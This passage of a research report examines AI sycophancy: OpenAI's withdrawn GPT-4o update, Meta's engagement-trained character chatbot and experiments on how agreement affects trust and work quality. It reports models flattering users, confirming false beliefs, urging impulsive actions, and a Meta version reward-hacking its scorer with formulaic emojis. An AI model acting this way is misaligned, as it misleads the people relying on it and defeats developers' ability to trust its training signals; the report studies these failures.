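A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and felt that something was off. One member told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account. It acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the concern never became part of the formal review.

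OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company's offline tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

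OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable figures and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

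The withdrawal does not show that most users had changed their minds. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a fall in average ratings after the launch. The A/B test may have measured quite accurately what most users liked. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their preference as enough evidence that the model was good.

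### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI is definite that it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, released the model without a sycophancy test, and gave users' reactions more weight than testers' doubts. It is less certain why the model became sycophantic, and calls its explanation an "early assessment". Changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem when combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

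Small changes can add up in this way because preference training responds sharply to the balance of rewards. In the earlier toy case, the assistant starts out giving an agreeable wrong answer 30% of the time. If the combined rewards favour the correct answer by 0.25 and β is 0.1, training cuts wrong answers to about 3%. A change that moves the balance 0.1 towards agreement raises the figure to 9%, which a tester could easily miss. Three such changes put agreement ahead by 0.05, and the assistant then gives the wrong answer 41% of the time.

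OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so its accounts cannot show how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company examined what went into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two reporters do not describe the tests behind that conclusion.

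The new reward cannot explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. That version, which staff called GG, dated from late March, before the April update introduced the reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

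Users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o in other ways too. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) link the model's sycophancy to an internal shift towards users' one-click feedback and away from professional evaluations. OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to choose between two replies millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on their choices. They also report that early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because users liked GPT-4o so much. If this is right, OpenAI had evidence before the April update that a model could become more popular without becoming much more capable.

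In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI, infers that the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a single reply a thumbs-up, and that this score was probably too easy to over-optimise. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. He had spoken to people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies, and says they were not thinking about user retention.

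Even so, retention could have influenced the model, because HH had won an A/B test in which its users came back more often. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, compares such a test to a step of reinforcement learning, since the company keeps an update if retention improves and drops it otherwise. But the step is small, because choosing one of five versions conveys at most 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5), whereas training can draw on millions of individual ratings. HH's sycophancy probably came more from its training than from the A/B test, which then gave OpenAI a reason to release it.

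### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

In late April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That might not have prevented the release. If the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, HH also did better on daily return visits, so it would have won on both measures during the test. A longer trial might have shown users growing tired of the flattery, but not mistakes they never discovered.

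On 2 May, OpenAI announced reforms that deal more directly with the release decision. It said it would block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or a poor personality, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The commitment to block launches matters most for professional users, because it lets OpenAI hold back a popular model when there is evidence that its work is unreliable.

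Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests that OpenAI designed to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty and factual accuracy as well as style. The company now also describes changes to tone in its public release notes, such as a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant.

OpenAI has revealed less about how it now uses ratings. In August 2025, it reported that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not specify the change. It added that it cared more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning in the latest Spec that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, where they most need its abilities. Under the Spec, the model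 should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences. An assistant that did this would tell the wholesaler's analyst about the double count, but a written aim does not determine how much weight it receives in training.

### The return of user signals

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and immediately removed access to GPT-4o. The technology newsletter Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing and apparently less prone to hallucination, but the launch provoked a large backlash from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5 was also less validating, and that some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

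OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o. It later said it did so because some paying subscribers preferred the model's warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to move uses such as creative brainstorming to another model. The need for more time has little to do with flattery, since replacing a tool without notice disrupts work even if the replacement is better. OpenAI used the subscribers' feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

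OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, Fortune (2026) reports, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, perhaps 100,000 people. That figure is weak evidence of how many had liked GPT-4o when it was the default, because users now had to seek it out.

Meanwhile, competition had increased the pressure to please users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to his announcement set a goal to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

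In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Schechner and colleagues report that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from using them. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said the signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily active users.

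User signals can also reveal faults that other tests miss. According to OpenAI's release notes, the 2026 model GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, where problems do not always show up in benchmarks. An accurate reply that misses the point of the question is of little use at work, and users are well placed to notice when this happens.

### Meta's openly engaging chatbot

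Meta openly set out to make one of its products more engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters offer entertainment and social connection rather than help with work. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of the model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

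Meta's main reward model learned from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. After each round of training, Meta tested the new version on users and collected fresh conversations for the next round.

The tests used two measures, which Nie and colleagues call breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages. If Y is 1 when user i engages in period d and 0 otherwise, then for n users and D periods:

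breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/D) Σ_d Yᵢ,d

Suppose the periods are days and 1,000 users have a total of 1,400 active days in a week, out of a possible 7,000. Breadth is then 0.20. The reported gains are relative, so a gain of 8.8% would raise breadth to about 0.218, or 1,523 active days.

Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all:

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

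Nie and colleagues do not give the unit of depth, but it could be messages sent. Because depth leaves out people who never engage, it can rise when casual users leave. If five people send 40 messages each and another five send four each, depth is 22 messages. If a new version drove away the entire second group, depth would rise to 40 even though nobody sent more messages. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense to read the two measures together.

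Each A/B test lasted seven days and typically gave the new version to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth and an 11.2% gain in depth. Letting users ask for pictures also raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting the characters send pictures unprompted helped raise it by another 2.1%. A company can therefore increase engagement repeatedly by changing the model, although these week-long tests could not reveal whether people later lost interest.

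### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and reduced depth by 2.9%. Its offline score on prompts from user traffic had looked excellent. The reward model rated its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testing, however, version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The chatbot's score rose while users became less engaged, which is reward hacking. Its replies also contained far more emojis, which the team came to see as formulaic and inauthentic. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It also tries to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally at about 60%, so that each version differs only moderately from the last.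 The next three versions followed these rules and engagement rose again, but a single failure is weak evidence for an exact limit.

Meta discovered the problem because its A/B test measured what it wanted to increase. OpenAI's test of HH could not reveal sycophancy in the same way because it measured users' approval and return visits, and both were good.

The emojis were also hard to remove by correcting the reward alone. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the training conversations as well. Flattery in old conversations might spread the same way, though Nie and colleagues did not test this.

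### Why Meta does not train directly on users' reactions

Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, including whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the annotators' preferences. But the team judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could exploit several biases in how people react.

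- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but rewarded the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on these ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed widely between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A model could predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
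- The predictions relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

The bias against clarifying questions could be especially harmful at work. An assistant reviewing the wholesaler's forecast might need to ask whether the trend figure already includes the promotion. Asking could save £20,000, but this kind of training would reward the question less than a confident paragraph of advice.

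Meta still uses the two predictions but limits their influence. It generates several replies to a prompt and ranks them with the reward model, using the predictions as additional scores. If the best reply scores high enough, it becomes an example for fine-tuning. The chatbot learns from these chosen replies and is not repeatedly adjusted to raise the predicted reactions. Han's team at Meta did use heart reactions as a direct reward, which somewhat reduced helpfulness and safety.

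### How much carries over to work tools

A social chatbot can show how a measure fails when a company trains a model to maximise it. Clarifying questions probably go unrewarded in a legal assistant too, and any reward model can become unreliable when training optimises too hard for its scores. But Meta's product cannot show how often engagement and accuracy conflict in professional work, because its A/B tests did not check whether replies were true. Enjoyment is also largely what people want when they chat with an invented character for fun, whereas an accountant can enjoy a conversation and still leave with the wrong figure.

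Meta did run standard tests on version 7, and they offer some indirect evidence. The table compares version 7's percentage scores with those of the general-purpose Llama model that Meta based it on.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3 70B | CharacterFlywheel version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 80.5 | 77.4 |
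| MBPP | Writing short programs | 86.0 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 94.8 | 93.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 46.7 | 39.3 |

Version 7 did worse on all eight tests, with large losses in programming and advanced maths. But training a model for almost any narrow purpose can weaken its other skills, and Meta had no comparison model given similar training without the aim of engagement. Version 7 also came before the public launch, so training on the reactions of millions of users cannot have caused the losses. Some useful qualities did improve. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, partly because annotators had marked and rewritten such replies.

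In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged each pair of replies. The trained reward models predicted a randomly chosen annotator's preference only about 60% of the time, but matched the annotators' preference on 71–73% of the pairs where all three agreed. Training on single, conflicting opinions worked about as well as training on unanimous ones. The team warns that this may not hold where factual precision matters, and suggests that such work may need stricter standards. Unanimity would not guarantee accuracy, since three annotators without the wholesaler's sales records could all prefer the reply that missed the double count.

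## Do people trust and return to assistants that agree with them?

In OpenAI's A/B test, users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and came back to it more often, but that version differed from its predecessor in several ways. Experiments can come closer to isolating the effect of agreement by giving people versions of the same model that differ mainly in how readily they side with the user. Researchers have used these experiments to study actual use, as well as trust, satisfaction and intention to return as reported in questionnaires. Only actual use is engagement, and there is much less evidence about it.

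### How much more often do assistants side with the user?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*, compared 11 models with human advisers. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. The researchers used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on the discussion site Reddit
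- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a conflict, all of which had ended in a verdict against the person posting
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as adding a supervisor's signature to a document without permission

The published summary says that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the gap is in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* followed the summary's wording and reported that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm someone's view. The counts appear in a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title as the published paper. On the advice requests, human advisers affirmed the user's action 39.1% of the time, while the models did so 87.4% of the time on average, with a range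 of 77.2% to 94.3%. The gap was therefore 48 points, and the models affirmed users 2.2 times as often as people did. On the forum posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero because the researchers had picked only posts with a verdict against the user, so no relative increase can be calculated.

Cheng and colleagues based these percentages only on replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit support from neutrality. This excluded 69% of the human replies to the advice requests and between 57% and 86% of each model's replies. When all replies are counted, humans explicitly affirmed the user's action in 12% of theirs, GPT-4o in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%. Two of the smaller models did so about as often as humans. Most of the models therefore affirmed users more often than humans did,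 but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the excluded replies are counted.

### What people say after an assistant agrees with them

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In each of the first two, about 800 people imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a single reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

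People whose assistant agreed with them rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6–8% more trust in the assistant's competence and 6–9% more trust in its integrity, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The 13% is an increase in an average rating, not in the number of people who would return. In the first experiment, the rating rose by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, from roughly 4.2 to 4.7. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether anyone came back.

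The less agreeable assistant in the live chats was also harsh, with instructions to find the user's behaviour "morally unacceptable" whatever the user described. The researchers had sought ambiguous conflicts, so this assistant may have been wrong about as often as the agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as support. Their results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but provide less evidence about whether people prefer flattery to an honest assessment.

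*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison, a neutral assistant. The model drafted each neutral reply, then removed any validating language in a second pass. In one experiment, 500 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o, without being told which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

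In another of the team's experiments, 391 people each rated either the agreeable or the neutral assistant on the kinds of support it gave. The agreeable one scored higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for making people feel recognised and valued (0.73) and for giving them certainty (0.39). The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. People seem to value agreement mainly for how it makes them feel, and can tell this apart from how useful the advice is.

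People do not always recognise an assistant's agreement as bias. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, 7% of people who had talked to the agreeable assistant spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving one. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three further experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Better judgement could not have justified the extra trust in the agreeable assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, because both assistants ran on the same model and their instructions fixed the verdict before the chat began.

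### Lower ratings, but no less use

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy, approval and use for the same assistants. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas. The default persona had no special instructions. The objective persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to stay respectful, but to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The mildly sycophantic persona was told to be supportive and to disagree only very gently, and the strongly sycophantic persona was told to put agreement ahead of factual accuracy.

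The researchers first ran the personas through standard tests. All four scored about the same when the questions gave no hint of what the user believed. They differed on a test called TruthfulQA, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong or alternative one. The objective persona still gave the correct answer at the end 81.9% of the time, the default persona 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

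Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to a persona and had each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them using a persona's feedback.

| Persona | Accuracy without pressure | Final accuracy under pressure | Exchanges per discussion | Discussions that left people less confident | Gain in email score (out of 5) |
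|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 3.57 | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 3.38 | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 3.41 | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 3.28 | 9.7% | 0.24 |

After the policy discussions, people rated the objective persona lower than the default one on all three measures of approval. The statistically adjusted differences, on five-point scales, were 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The objective persona also scored lower than both sycophantic personas for respect and satisfaction.

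However, neither sycophantic persona received significantly higher approval scores than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default may already have been agreeable enough. On one set of questions where 50% would be neutral, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery, but the strongly sycophantic persona lost 51 points of accuracy under pressure relative to the default.

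Although people rated the objective persona lower, they exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others, in both the discussions and the email task. Lower approval therefore doesn't always mean less engagement, at least within a single session. But the participants were paid, had to complete a minimum number of exchanges and could not go beyond seven in a discussion. None of them had to decide whether to use the assistant again the next day, so the study can't show whether the lower ratings would eventually have led people to stop using it.

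The personas also made little difference to what people believed or wrote. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, whichever persona they talked to. They were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective persona than to the default, although the evidence for an overall difference between personas was borderline after correction for multiple tests. The policy questions had no agreed answers, so we can't tell whether losing confidence was an improvement. In the email task, a language model graded the drafts, and its grades showed no significant difference in final quality. The emails were simple, so better feedback had little room to improve them.

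Naveed and Fain's study gives only limited support to the conclusion that people prefer less accurate assistants. It measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, so no participant rated an assistant after watching it abandon a correct fact. Their instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked either being contradicted or the tone in which the objective persona did it. If the problem was tone, a company could fix it without making the assistant less accurate.

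### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Data from everyday use avoid the artificial setting of experiments, but they make causes harder to establish. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used an automated, privacy-preserving system to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or make decisions for them that depend on their own values. The most common route to false beliefs was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what the user already thought, while outright invention was rare.

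The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The team examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this was true of all three kinds.

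The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. Conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief still received more approval than average. When a user had acted or made a judgement against their own values, approval was well below average, and the user often expressed regret. Users seem to lower their ratings for harm only when they notice it.

These data do not show that agreement caused the high ratings. Users choose whether to give feedback, and those who do may be unusual. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply. People who come for reassurance may also be easier to please than people with a difficult technical problem, although the patterns were consistent across subjects. Disempowerment potential also covers more than inaccuracy, including things like writing a user's romantic messages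 word for word.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard Anthropic reward model favoured disempowering replies, as users' ratings appeared to. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answers. Picking from more answers did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering ones. The reward model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it did not favour disempowering replies.

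### When flattery costs an assistant trust

People do not always trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots moved towards the user's opinion, while the other two kept to a balanced view. One chatbot in each pair paid compliments, and the other kept a neutral tone.

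University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports that adapting to the user's opinion made a chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust when it also paid compliments, but made it seem more authentic and increased trust when it kept a neutral tone. The paper's explanation is that people noticed the shifting opinions much less when there were no compliments. Compliments could also increase trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social presence, but combining them with a change of opinion to match the user's looked like an attempt to please.

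Cheng and colleagues also varied agreement and style separately in their first experiment, and found tentative evidence of a similar pattern. When the replies were plain and machine-like, agreement raised trust in the assistant's integrity by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. A warm, informal style reduced that gain by 0.57 points, to almost nothing, though the estimate is imprecise. Style did not significantly change how much agreement convinced people that they were in the right. People may therefore trust an effusive assistant less and still be swayed by it.

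If users react badly to obvious flattery, a company that watches its ratings has a reason to remove the compliments, as OpenAI did after complaints about GPT-4o. It has less reason to remove quiet agreement, which Sun and Wang found could increase trust. Quiet agreement is more dangerous at work because it can pass for a check. The wholesaler's analyst could skip over "great forecast!", but a measured paragraph explaining why 12,000 cases is a sound estimate would look like the assistant had tested the number.

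### What users do when they notice

Some users notice when an assistant agrees too readily and change how they use it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described asking the same question in different ways, comparing answers with those of other assistants, and submitting work whose quality they already knew.

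One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up business deliberately gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported all of them. The same user reported setting it up to challenge faulty reasoning, and also switching to a rival, Grok. Another lost all motivation for a project after concluding that ChatGPT's encouragement was flattery. Others stopped discussing personal matters with AI and used it only for practical tasks, or learned to skip the compliments.

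A company would still count people who skip the praise or write custom instructions as active users, but it would lose those who move to a rival. Customising came up in roughly 8% of the discussions by the researchers' keyword count, while about 1.3% mentioned a loss of trust. Positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour were about as common as negative ones (around 10% and 9%), partly because some people valued the emotional support.

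Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about sycophancy in ChatGPT. People who never notice it have no reason to post, so the study can't show how many users notice it or leave because of it. The detection methods are more informative than the percentages, because nearly all of them require the user to already know the answer or consult another source. The founder could recognise bad advice because the ideas were deliberately bad, but someone who asks for help because they are unsure can't check the advice this way.

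### Does the preference fade over several weeks?

Flattery might please people at first but irritate them with repetition. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group without one. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. Many involved something unwise the person had done or was considering, so agreement could do harm.

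Throughout the three weeks, people with the agreeable assistant found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt better understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster. But they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

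Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from people close to them. They generally preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the agreeable assistant than among those with the neutral one. The effect was small (0.19 standard deviations), but it appeared early and lasted throughout the study.

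Dropout, however, did not differ significantly between the agreeable, neutral and challenging versions. About 16% of participants assigned to an assistant failed to complete all 12 sessions. Payment probably explains much of this result, since participants earned money for their time and a bonus for finishing. Disagreement was not unpleasant enough to drive paid participants away, but unpaid customers might still leave.

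The experiment bears on OpenAI's promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A company that compared how helpful people found the agreeable and neutral assistants after three weeks would still have picked the agreeable one. Over a longer period, people might discover that some of the advice was bad, but the assistants kept no memory between conversations and the researchers did not score the advice for accuracy.

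### How far do these findings apply at work?

Most of this evidence concerns personal conflicts and political opinions, where people often want to feel understood and there may be no correct answer. An accountant checking a tax calculation usually wants the right figure. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, agreement improved ratings of emotional support far more than ratings of practical advice, so agreement may well appeal less when people mainly want information. Software development also had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential in Anthropic's data, but that measure was designed around personal beliefs and values and could easily miss cases where an assistant approved faulty code.

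Professional work also has features that could make agreement more persuasive. People are often attached to work they have produced, and models may praise it more when they are told whose it is. One of Naveed and Fain's tests compared feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without the user claiming to have written them. Where the feedback differed, the claim made it more positive in 79.5% of comparisons for the default persona and 64.4% for the objective persona. People also tend to use an assistant at work as an impartial reviewer, and in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

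The finding most likely to carry over to professional work is that users approve less of an assistant that disagrees with them when they have already taken a position and cannot easily check who is right. That describes an analyst with a finished forecast much better than a programmer who can run the code. The drop in approval probably also depends on tone, and there may be little or none when the assistant explains an error, such as a double count, clearly and without condescension.

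The evidence that agreement brings people back is much weaker. In the experiments, people said they would return to agreeable assistants, but those who had a less agreeable one sent as many messages and completed as many sessions as those who had an agreeable one. Employees may have even less freedom than paid volunteers, because their employer often chooses the assistant. None of these experiments tested whether professionals would freely choose to use an assistant again after using it for a task with a correct answer and later learning whether it had been right.

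## Do agreeable or persuasive assistants make professional work worse?

Most of the experiments on trust and ratings did not grade anyone's work. Researchers who did grade it asked slightly different questions. One team of computer scientists gave the same students both an agreeable and a corrective assistant. Most studies in consulting and medicine compare work done with and without an assistant, or look at what people do when its advice is wrong. These studies are better at measuring the damage wrong advice does than at explaining why people accepted it.

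### Programming: novices whose assistant confirms their mistakes

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two programs that train machine-learning models, one to predict people's incomes and the other to predict wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts, and they had 10 to 15 minutes per program. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since superseded.

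The researchers scored each repaired model by its F1 score, which combines how many of the true cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right. They then calculated how far the student had moved from the broken program towards a fully repaired one:

improvement = (student's F1 − original F1) / (best F1 − original F1)

If the original program scored 0.40 and the full repair scored 0.80, a student who reached 0.60 would have closed half the gap, an improvement of 50%. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, and the 5% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Scores with the agreeable chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made their program worse.

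Two researchers labelled every question, reply and change to the code to see how this happened. They counted a stretch of work as over-reliance if the student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student then acted on it inappropriately. Students spent 47% of their time this way with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. This definition exaggerates the contrast, because it requires the chatbot to confirm a misconception, which the corrective one rarely did. But students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar extent, so they did not become more cautious with the one that was misleading them. One student, who later explained that "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", spent several turns trying to run irrelevant code it had given in answer to a mistaken question.

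Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the two chatbots that related to agreement. Five mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting, and twelve noticed none. Several students attributed poor results to how they had phrased their questions. Students rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and for how much their program had improved, but their ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. One student believed that a model with only six features could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data). The corrective chatbot accurately explained that it was, but the student ignored the explanation and then rated that chatbot unreliable.

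The size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary assistants. Bo and colleagues told the agreeable chatbot to be sycophantic, and they gave both chatbots a list of the student's misconceptions, drawn up by another model that had seen the solutions. This made correcting mistakes much easier for the corrective chatbot than for an ordinary assistant, which has to find them itself. Professional programmers also hold fewer misconceptions than students. On the other hand, the students could see their program's test scores, an objective check that many professionals lack, and this did not protect them in the time they had.

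The researchers also made students write down their theories about the errors before using a chatbot. In pilot sessions, people who only asked what was wrong with the code revealed little about their own beliefs, and the two chatbots then behaved much alike. The wholesaler's analyst could likewise ask "What is wrong with this forecast?", which gives an agreeable assistant much less to agree with than "The trend and the promotion come to 12,000, don't they?"

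### Consulting: a case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The firm's senior staff designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' normal work. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe over 18 tasks, which ranged from brainstorming to writing a memo. Those with GPT-4, then the most capable model available, completed 12% more of the tasks and worked 25% faster than those without AI. Graders gave their answers an average of 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the group without AI.

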